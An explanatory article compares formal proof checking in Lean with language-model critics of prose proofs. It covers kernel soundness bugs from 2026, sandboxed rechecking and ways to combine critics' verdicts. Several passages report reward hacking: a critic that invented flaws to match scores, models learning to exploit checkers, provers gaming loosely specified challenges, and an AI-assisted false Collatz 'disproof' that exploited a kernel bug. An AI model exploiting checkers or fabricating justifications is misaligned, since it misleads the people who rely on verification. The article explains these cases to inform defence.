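# Formal proof checking and natural-language critique as ways to verify mathematical reasoning

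## What is being checked when a proof is checked?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from agreed assumptions and previously proved results. Checking a proof means deciding whether the argument succeeds. For most of the history of mathematics, people did this by reading. An author showed a manuscript to colleagues, a journal sent it to referees, and the theorem entered the literature if nobody found a serious gap. Software now offers two other ways. A person or an AI system can translate the argument into a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every inference. Alternatively, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the argument as written and look for errors.

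### Answers, theorems and arguments

Someone who checks a piece of mathematics may want to know whether its final answer is right, whether its theorem is true, or whether its written argument is valid. A final answer is a number or formula, which a checker can compare with the correct one if it is already known. A theorem is a claim whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. A written argument is valid if each step follows from the assumptions and the steps before it.

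A wrong argument can lead to a right answer. Striking the 6 from the top and bottom of 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid, since striking the 3 from the top and bottom of 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. The same can happen with a published proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error. The theorem is true, and a correct proof followed in 1976. A valid argument from true assumptions, however, always has a true conclusion.

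Not every flaw is as serious as Kempe's. The company Axiom Math recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Strictly speaking, those papers contained invalid steps, but the errors never threatened the theorem.

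Researchers have measured how often AI systems reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took competition problems that have a final answer, kept only the solutions in which a model had reached the correct one, and asked human judges to grade the reasoning. When the proof had to be correct as well, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Both models and their figures are now old, but the difference between them shows that we can't tell from a final-answer score how often the reasoning is correct. Many problems also have no final answer to check, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes.

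### Two kinds of checker

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks definitions, statements and proofs that people or AI systems write in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most widely used; others include Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, describe a formal proof as a finite sequence of applications of explicit rules, axioms and definitions to strings of symbols. The correctness of each application depends only on the form of the symbols, so a machine can check it without understanding the subject. In Lean, a small component called the kernel does this. Somebody must first write the proof in the formal language, usually with the help of Mathlib, Lean's community-reviewed library of definitions and theorems. The check establishes only that the proof is correct, not that its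 result is interesting. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

A critic is a language model that reads a solution in ordinary language and judges it, step by step or as a whole. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given a problem and a proof, this critic lists the issues it finds, then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. A critic doesn't need the proof translated into a formal language, so it can attempt any written argument. But there is no fixed set of rules for deciding whether a step in prose is acceptable, and a critic can be wrong in ways that a reader of its report will not notice. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test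 of such judges on university mathematics, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, praised the structure of a proof and gave it 0.9 out of 1, though the proof lacked a necessary assumption about connectivity.

A critic can also reach a correct verdict without a sound reason for it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but markedly worse when they had to justify the answer in detail. The gap was smaller in the best and largest models.

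### A very short Lean file

The following file states and proves that a whole number added to itself gives an even number.

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : (n + n) % 2 = 0   -- the statement
  := by omega                                        -- the proof
```

The first line is the formal statement. It names the theorem, introduces an arbitrary natural number `n`, and states that `n + n` leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here is one command, `omega`, that calls an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic with whole numbers. Lean ignores the text after the double dashes. Changing the 0 to a 1 makes the command fail, because the statement is then false.

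While a proof is unfinished, its writer can put the word `sorry` in its place:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : (n + n) % 2 = 0 := by sorry
```

Lean accepts this with a warning. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder, useful for laying out the skeleton of a proof before filling it in. It uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's reference documentation. Lean would therefore also accept the false version with remainder 1, with the same warning. To check whether a theorem relies on a `sorry`, either directly or through another result, one can type `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name and look for `sorryAx` in the output.

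A statement that ends in `sorry` is also a convenient way to give an AI system a problem. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives an example with Bernoulli's inequality, which says that 1 + *nx* is at most (1 + *x*)ⁿ for every *x* above −1 and every positive whole number *n*. The system receives the formal statement, followed by `sorry`, and a proof in ordinary language. It must replace the `sorry` with a proof that Lean accepts, without changing the statement.

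Because Lean checks the proof, a human reader can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems with Lean files, which Quartz (2026) reported contained no `sorry`s. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs in the files and 55.6 kilobytes of statements for experts to read. But the statements included 218 definitions written for the purpose, which the community had not vetted, and four weeks after publication experts still disagreed about whether one of the ten formalizations had the meaning claimed for it. The absence of `sorry`s could not settle that dispute, because it concerns only the proofs.

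### All horses are the same colour

A well-known false proof shows what a checker has to catch. It uses induction, which proves in two steps that something holds for every whole number from 1 upwards. The base case is a proof that it holds for 1, and the inductive step is a proof that whenever it holds for some number *N*, it also holds for *N* + 1. Su's *All Horses are the Same Color* gives the argument in this form.

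The claim is that all the horses in any group have the same colour. This is obvious for a group of one. Now suppose it is true of every group of *N* horses, and take a group of *N* + 1. If we leave out the last horse, the remaining *N* have the same colour by assumption. If we leave out the first horse instead, the remaining *N* also have the same colour. So all *N* + 1 horses have the same colour, and by induction the claim holds for groups of every size.

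The error is in the step from one horse to two. The argument rests on an unstated assumption that some horses belong to both groups of *N*, since only those horses connect the colour of the first horse with the colour of the last. With three horses, the middle one belongs to both groups. With two, one group contains only the first horse and the other only the last, so no horse connects them. Every later step is valid, but the proof fails because it also needs this first step.

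Someone who tried to formalize this proof would get stuck at exactly that point, because Lean would demand a horse common to both groups and for *N* = 1 there is none to supply. A critic would have to notice the empty overlap by reading, and might instead pass over it, since the text has the familiar shape of an induction. (This particular puzzle is so common on the web that a model's success with it would prove little.)

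A reader can reject the proof that all horses have the same colour without finding its mistake, because horses plainly come in several colours. If we replace "have the same colour" with "belong to the same species" throughout, the conclusion becomes true but the argument still fails at the same step. A checker should accept the new version if its job is to judge the theorem, but reject it if its job is to judge the argument, so we need to know which job it was given before we can say it has erred.

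### Verdicts and errors

A checker can accept an item, reject it, or abstain, which means that it answers "undecided". The item itself may be correct or wrong. That gives six possible outcomes:

| | Accepts | Rejects | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct item** | right verdict | false rejection | no verdict |
| **Wrong item** | false acceptance | right verdict | no verdict |

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct items it rejects. Its coverage is the share of items on which it reaches a verdict. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Soundness is of little use without coverage, because a program that answered "undecided" to everything would be sound.

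Suppose a critic has a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate of 10% each. If it reads 1,000 proofs and half are correct, it accepts 450 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so one accepted proof in ten is wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts 90 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted proofs are wrong. Harder problems are likely to produce fewer correct proofs, so the critic needs a lower false acceptance rate for its acceptance to mean much.

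Human judges can also abstain. Dekoninck and colleagues allowed their judges to decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted to follow. Declining doesn't change the proof's status, and the same is true when a proof assistant has no complete proof to check. If Lean reports an error, it has rejected one particular formal proof. This doesn't settle whether the theorem is true, since another proof may succeed.

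To show that a statement is false, someone has to prove its negation, for instance by producing a counterexample. Failing to find a proof of the statement is not enough. For example, Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal verification came only in November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported. The statement was true in the years between, even though Lean had no complete proof of it.

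### Why the choice of checker matters now

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, all produced by an internal AI model. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they regard as normal for research at this level. They also note that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 3,600 or so without a published result are undecided rather than refuted.

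OpenAI promised Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" in its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Quanta Magazine put it at about a third. On either count, most of the results came only as text for someone to read. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

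Expert readers cannot keep up with this. One of the 372 results is a proof, formalized in Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, as saying that the paper was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

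Some critics of the release doubt that better checkers would help. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their own work, and that a flood of manuscripts will exhaust the attention this takes. They have a point about understanding, since neither a proof assistant nor a critic can understand a proof on a mathematician's behalf. Their objection to checking itself is weaker, because a sign error is wrong whether or not anyone has absorbed the paper, and knowing which papers contain such errors helps more when experts have less attention to spare.

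AI developers also need checkers for training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For proofs, the score can come from a proof assistant or, as at DeepSeek, from a critic. People can hardly grade proofs at the scale required. Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 expert judges and four weeks to grade about 5,000 proofs, while Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 training problems, each of which a model may attempt many times. Training also rewards any flawed proofs the checker accepts, so the model learns to produce them.

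Cost can determine how proofs are checked even when no model is being trained. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proof quality, describes a plan, later dropped, to build its benchmark from problems that ask for a proof. The strongest models judged proofs well but were too expensive to run at the scale the benchmark needed, and the cheaper ones were either too inaccurate or biased in favour of particular models' proofs.

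## How does a proof assistant check a proof, and can it be wrong?

A proof assistant expands a source file into a completely explicit proof and checks that proof by fixed rules. If the rules are consistent and the program applies them correctly, it never accepts a false theorem. Logicians know a good deal about the rules, but the program can contain mistakes. In July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of a famous conjecture because of a mistake in its kernel, and people who then looked for more mistakes found them.

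### From source file to proof term

Lean processes a file one command at a time, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains. A parser turns each command's text into a tree that records how its parts fit together. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language people write in. It expands abbreviations and fills in what the writer left implicit. In the theorem `double_is_even`, for example, the writer typed only `n + n`, and the elaborator determines that the plus sign means addition of natural numbers. It also rewrites recursive definitions, which refer to themselves, using basic forms of recursion that always terminate. Without a restriction like this, a person could define a function with *f*(0) = *f*(0) + 1, subtract *f*(0) from both sides and get 0 = 1.

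The core language is a type theory. Every expression in it has a type, which tells us what kind of thing it is: 3 has the type "natural number". Lean treats a statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type, or proof term. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type that the theorem claims. Here is a small example:

```lean
theorem and_flip (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
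  And.intro h.right h.left
```

`P` and `Q` are arbitrary statements, `∧` means "and", and `h` is an assumed proof of "P and Q". In the proof term on the second line, `h.right` is the part of `h` that proves Q, `h.left` is the part that proves P, and `And.intro` joins the two into a proof of "Q and P". If we swapped `h.right` and `h.left`, the expression would prove "P and Q" instead, and Lean would report a type error.

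People rarely write long proofs in this way. They use tactics, which are commands that build the term for them:

```lean
theorem and_flip' (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the goal "Q and P" into two goals, and each `exact` supplies a proof of one of them. The result is the same term as before. Other tactics do much more, such as `omega`, which finds the whole proof of `double_is_even`. A short term can still require a long check. *Lecture 4*, part of an introductory course, shows that for 2 + 2 = 4 the tactic `decide` produces the term `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`, which contains no arithmetic. The term relies on a procedure that returns "true" when the equation holds, and the kernel has to run that procedure to check the term.

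The kernel receives the finished term and the statement. It computes the term's type and compares it with the statement. If they match, the kernel adds the theorem to the results that later commands can use. Otherwise, it reports an error.

### Why the kernel matters most

The elaborator and the tactics are large programs that users can extend. Mistakes in them are common but mostly harmless, because the kernel checks the complete term however it was produced. For example, the automatic tactic `grind` could recently treat two forms of the same binary number as different numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, this led in one case to a proof that the kernel rejected, so no false theorem was accepted.

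The kernel can be small because it doesn't search for anything. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book for people who want to write their own checkers, describes it as having only the machinery needed to construct elements of Lean's logical language. The kernel can fail to recognize that two expressions are equal even though each equals a third, and people can write code that makes it run forever. These quirks can prevent Lean from accepting a valid proof, but the Lean Language Reference states that they don't affect soundness and cause no trouble in practice.

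A theorem's statement is less protected than its proof. The statement also passes through the parser and the elaborator, and the kernel checks only their output. Any file can define new notation, so a dishonest author could make an easy statement look like a hard one.

### Axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one:

```lean
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : Nat, n = 0
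theorem one_is_zero : 1 = 0 := shortcut 1
#print axioms one_is_zero
```

The first line declares an axiom that every natural number is 0. The kernel accepts the theorem on the second line because 1 = 0 follows from that axiom. The third line produces a list that includes `shortcut`.

Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls standard and benign. The axiom `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock on a clock face. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. A theorem's list of axioms may also contain `sorryAx`, which marks a missing proof, or a name with `_native` in it. The latter means that Lean ran a compiled program to do a calculation and accepted the result without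 checking it, so the theorem also depends on the compiler. Any other name is an assumption that somebody added, and the proof depends on that assumption being true.

### Is Lean's logic consistent?

Even a kernel that applies its rules perfectly would be useless if those rules led to a contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in an early foundation of mathematics in 1901, when he considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves, which is an element of itself exactly if it isn't. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes two remedies. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms for set theory that rule out such a set, and Russell developed type theory, in which the set's definition is a syntax error. Most mathematicians today work, at least in principle, in a descendant of Zermelo's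 system called ZFC. Lean uses a descendant of Russell's type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between type theory and ZFC set theory. To match a theory like Lean's, ZFC needs the extra assumption that there are strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Werner's work and later work by Mario Carneiro established that Lean's type theory is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many of these cardinals, meaning that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. This doesn't prove that either is free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so comparing it with a well-studied system is about the best anyone can hope for.

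Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved a closer connection for statements of second-order arithmetic, which concern natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Such a statement has a proof in Lean's type theory if and only if it has one in ZFC with the extra cardinals. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one such statement. A mathematician who trusts this extension of set theory therefore has no reason to worry that Lean's rules would allow a proof of the conjecture if it were false.

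These results are about the rules on paper. The kernel is a C++ program that somebody wrote to apply them.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture claims that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

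*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to a missing check in the official kernel's handling of inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. One inductive type can occur inside another, as in a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles the inner type by making a simplified copy of it. If an input to the inner type was not used in the type's contents, that input was left out of the copy, and the kernel never checked it. A meaningless expression in that position could lead the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, the statement that should have no proof, and from there a proof of anything.

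Nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in the programming language Rust, did check that position. But it had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked out one component of a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

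Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs around that time.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers posted a fix within an hour. The bug was in the program, not in the type theory behind it. Anyone was unlikely to hit it by accident, because the elaborator would normally have caught the bad expression. An exploit had to bypass the elaborator by using metaprogramming, which is Lean code that constructs definitions and proofs, to send a declaration straight to the kernel.

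### More bugs, found with AI

Before the Collatz case, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. The kernel had failed to check that certain definitions contained no leftover variables, which have no fixed meaning outside the context that introduced them. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The search led to six more fixes.

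The Lean Language Reference classes three of the six bugs as soundness problems, which could have produced a false theorem, one as a possible soundness problem, and two as neither. One of the three arose because the kernel failed to recognize that certain types might be statements. Of the six, only this bug affected people who rechecked proofs in a separate process with the official kernel alone. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all six, and that these bugs too could be reached only through metaprogramming. A second postmortem, on the whole bug hunt, followed on 24 August.

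Rocq had similar problems, and an AI model helped to find seven bugs in its kernel.

A correct kernel can also fail because of the software beneath it. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying its usual check marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. It had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings, not in the kernel's logic, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

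In all of these cases, a person or an AI system is searching for a weakness. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt "honest" if the goal is a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes, and "malicious" if it exploits bugs or misleads the user. An honest author can rely on the check marks in the editor and the list of axioms. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the requester intended, because a model trained to satisfy a checker may learn to exploit it.

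### Rechecking a proof from outside

Lean stores the complete proof term, so a different program can recheck it. For proofs that may be malicious, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which they originally built for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a solution file containing the same statement and a proof.

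According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* first processes the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read and change. It then exports the definitions and proof terms and examines them outside the sandbox. It checks that the two statements are the same, including every definition they depend on, so a solution can't redefine a symbol unnoticed. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

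This protection is limited when a challenge leaves part of the statement for the prover to fill in. Suppose the challenge is to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to *X*, where the prover is meant to replace *X* with "true" or "false". The prover could instead replace *X* with the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, such challenges always need an additional verifier, who may be a human.

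The Lean Language Reference's notice of the fix, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, says that comparator with only the official kernel would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, and advises users to update nanoda as well. The public website that runs comparator now uses nanoda by default. Since version 4.35.0, Lean also has a command, `lake check`, that exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it uses all five kernels that come with Lean, plus a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The ordinary version might give a wrong answer instead.

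For very large proofs, even the first check can be difficult. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to examine the result. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura acknowledges that the current method of checking with external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. The strongest form of checking is therefore hardest to apply to the proofs that people are least able to read. Smaller projects may go without it because nobody has run it. Xena notes that people had not yet systematically tested many of the Lean files that OpenAI released in October, though he had no reason to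 expect failures.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

A second kernel helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its code for inductive types was adapted directly from the official code. *Lean4Lean* reports that the checker can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro wrote it in Lean to make it possible to prove theorems about the checker. That work was unfinished, and the consistency proof didn't yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that completing this part would have exposed the bug.

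In October 2026 Lean began including con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean that has a complete consistency proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains structures in which all of them are true. `False` is not true in any model, so if the set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of `False`. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that caused the Collatz case. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

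This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but this would matter only if the proof depended on the bug and con-leche contained a mistake that a correct proof would have revealed.

Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the software that executes compiled programs, and these may have bugs that the theorem doesn't cover. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof would be very unlikely to pass both checkers.

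| Kernel | Language | What its developers have proved | What a user still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | No proof about the program | No relevant mistakes in the kernel, compiler or runtime |
| nanoda | Rust | No proof about the program | The same, for a separately written program |
| lean4lean | Lean | Part of its correctness; completion expected within months, as of October 2026 | The unproved part is correct; Lean's compiler and runtime work |
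| con-leche | Lean | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | The set theory is consistent; the official kernel checked the proof correctly; Lean's compiler and runtime work |
| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's algorithm | The proofs about both programs are sound; Aeneas represents Rust correctly; Rust's compiler and runtime work |

### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, thinks this approach is misguided. Two days after the report of the Collatz bug, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda hadn't caught the Collatz bug either. He compares storing proof terms for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work.

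Paulson's alternative dates from the 1970s. Robin Milner designed a programming language in which a program can create an object of the type "theorem" only by calling the kernel's rules of inference. The language prevents the rest of the program from forging a theorem, so the proof doesn't need to be stored. Paulson also objects to how much Lean and Rocq build into their kernels. Isabelle and the related HOL systems start from a few simple principles and derive inductive types and recursive functions from them. The derivations are laborious, but a mistake in one can't make the system inconsistent, because the code lies outside the kernel. Paulson claims that Isabelle has had far fewer soundness bugs than certain other systems, not that it is free of them.

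In his postmortem of 1 August, de Moura interprets the same event the opposite way. He argues that the independent check made the attack harder, because the disproof needed different bugs in two separate programs and one of the bugs was already fixed. He also argues that proof terms help when the author is malicious. Such an author might alter the running program's memory and bypass the elaborator, but a kernel in a separate process can still examine the exported term and reject it.

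The later evidence favours de Moura on the usefulness of a second checker. Nanoda caught all six mistakes that Selsam's search found, including at least three that threatened soundness, which shows that a separately written checker can reject what the official kernel accepts. This isn't quite the example Paulson asked for, because people found these bugs by looking for them, not because nanoda had rejected a theorem that someone believed.

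Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel holds up better. The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, the sort of feature he would keep out of the kernel, and four of the twelve kernel changes in Lean 4.33.0 concern such types. Con-leche instead keeps the features in the kernel and proves that they are safe. For people who want the strongest guarantee, Paulson himself recommends something similar, a verified version of the small system HOL Light called Candle.

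### What an accepted proof establishes

If Lean accepts a theorem and the checker worked correctly, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. For a proof written in good faith, the 2026 bugs give little reason to doubt the checker. For an unreviewed proof from an AI system, acceptance by the official kernel alone is weaker evidence. But a false theorem could pass comparator with all the kernels only if a flaw affected every kernel, or if comparator or its sandbox had a fault.

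Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't show whether the formal statement is the one we wanted. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that was easy to prove. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since it was valid for the statement as written.

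## How does a language model check a proof written in ordinary language?

A critic works from the original problem and the author's own text, so it avoids misleading formal statements such as Karazoupis's. But a language model usually chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness, so two readings of the same proof can end in different verdicts. People who build critics have to decide what each reading should look for and how to combine several readings.

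### What goes in and what comes out

A critic receives the problem and the proposed solution. It may also receive a reference solution, which is a proof experts already accept, and a marking scheme, which assigns points to parts of the argument. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the version with both additions "full" and the version with neither "blind". One of its test problems, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, concerns the digits of *n*ᵏ written in base 2*n*. The marking scheme in the full version specifies that a formula for each digit is worth one point out of seven, while a critic in the blind version has to work out which steps matter.

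A correct proof may take a different approach from the reference solution. The prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) therefore describes the marking scheme as advisory and instructs the critic to credit different steps that play the same logical role. Open problems have no reference solution, so a critic usually has to check new research without one.

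The instructions affect what the critic looks for. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, published a prompt for checking solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It instructs the critic to find problems without repairing them, log every step, and sort each problem into one of two classes. A critical error, such as concluding from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*, breaks the argument. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this would give 2 > 3.) The critic then skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The critic assumes the step is true and continues, so one report can list several faults.

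*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes another prompt, which tells the model to act as a strict grader who doesn't know much mathematics. The model must quote and examine a few sentences at a time until it has covered the whole proof. This makes it harder for the model to pass over a difficult paragraph with a general remark.

The model can return "correct" or "incorrect", a score, a verdict on each step, or a written report. A score is enough to rank several proofs, but an author needs the report to repair one.

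### Scores with and without reasons

Some checkers give a score without writing anything first. They are usually called reward models, because developers use their scores as rewards in training. An outcome reward model gives one score for the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Reward models take little compute to run, but a reader can't tell from a score of 0.3 what the supposed mistake was.

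A reasoning critic writes an analysis of the proof before giving its verdict. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so the analysis can change the verdict. The critic can redo a calculation or find a small case where a general claim fails. Writing the analysis takes much more computation than giving only a verdict, but it gives a person an objection to check.

A critic's written reason may not be the real basis for its score. Shao and colleagues at first rewarded their critic only for matching experts' scores, and saw that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw. They then trained a second critic to judge whether the first one's objections were real and justified its score, and added this judgment to the reward. The average quality of the first critic's analyses, as rated by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its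 scores were as accurate as before.

Ospanov and colleagues' system reverses the usual order by first asking a model to defend every possible grade from 0 to 7, then asking the same model to rate how fair each defence is. Most further ratings go to the grades that look most promising or that the system has rated least often.

### Combining several readings

A critic may miss an error on one run and find it on another, so most systems run it several times. The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a majority vote. A stricter rule, called pessimistic verification, rejects the proof if the critic finds an error on any run, while an optimistic rule rejects it only if the critic finds one on every run.

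Suppose a model reports an error in 30% of its readings of a wrong proof, because the error is hard to see, and in 5% of its readings of a correct proof. Suppose also that the readings are independent. Under the strict rule, a proof passes only if the model reports no error in any of eight readings. A correct proof passes with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so the rule rejects about 34% of correct proofs. A wrong proof passes with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.06.

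| Rule | Wrong proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 5% |
| Eight readings, any objection rejects | 94% | 34% |
| Eight readings, at least five must object | 6% | less than 0.01% |
| Eight readings, all must object | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

The majority vote catches fewer wrong proofs than a single reading does, because voting amplifies whatever the critic does most often, and here the critic usually misses the error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found something similar on olympiad solutions. Majority voting made almost no difference however many readings they used, while the strict rule kept improving with more readings.

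The strict rule becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of readings grows. Shao and colleagues stopped their search on a problem when a proof passed 64 readings. If the critic raised a false objection in 5% of readings, about 96% of correct proofs would fail that test. For 90% of correct proofs to pass, it could raise one in only about one reading in 600.

Real readings are not independent, however, because the same model produces them from the same text. If a critic always objected to the same 5% of correct proofs and never to the others, eight readings would reject 5% of correct proofs, rather than the 34% expected from independent readings. The true figure probably lies between the two. This dependence also limits how much repeated reading helps catch wrong proofs, because if the model cannot recognize an error, 64 readings will miss it too.

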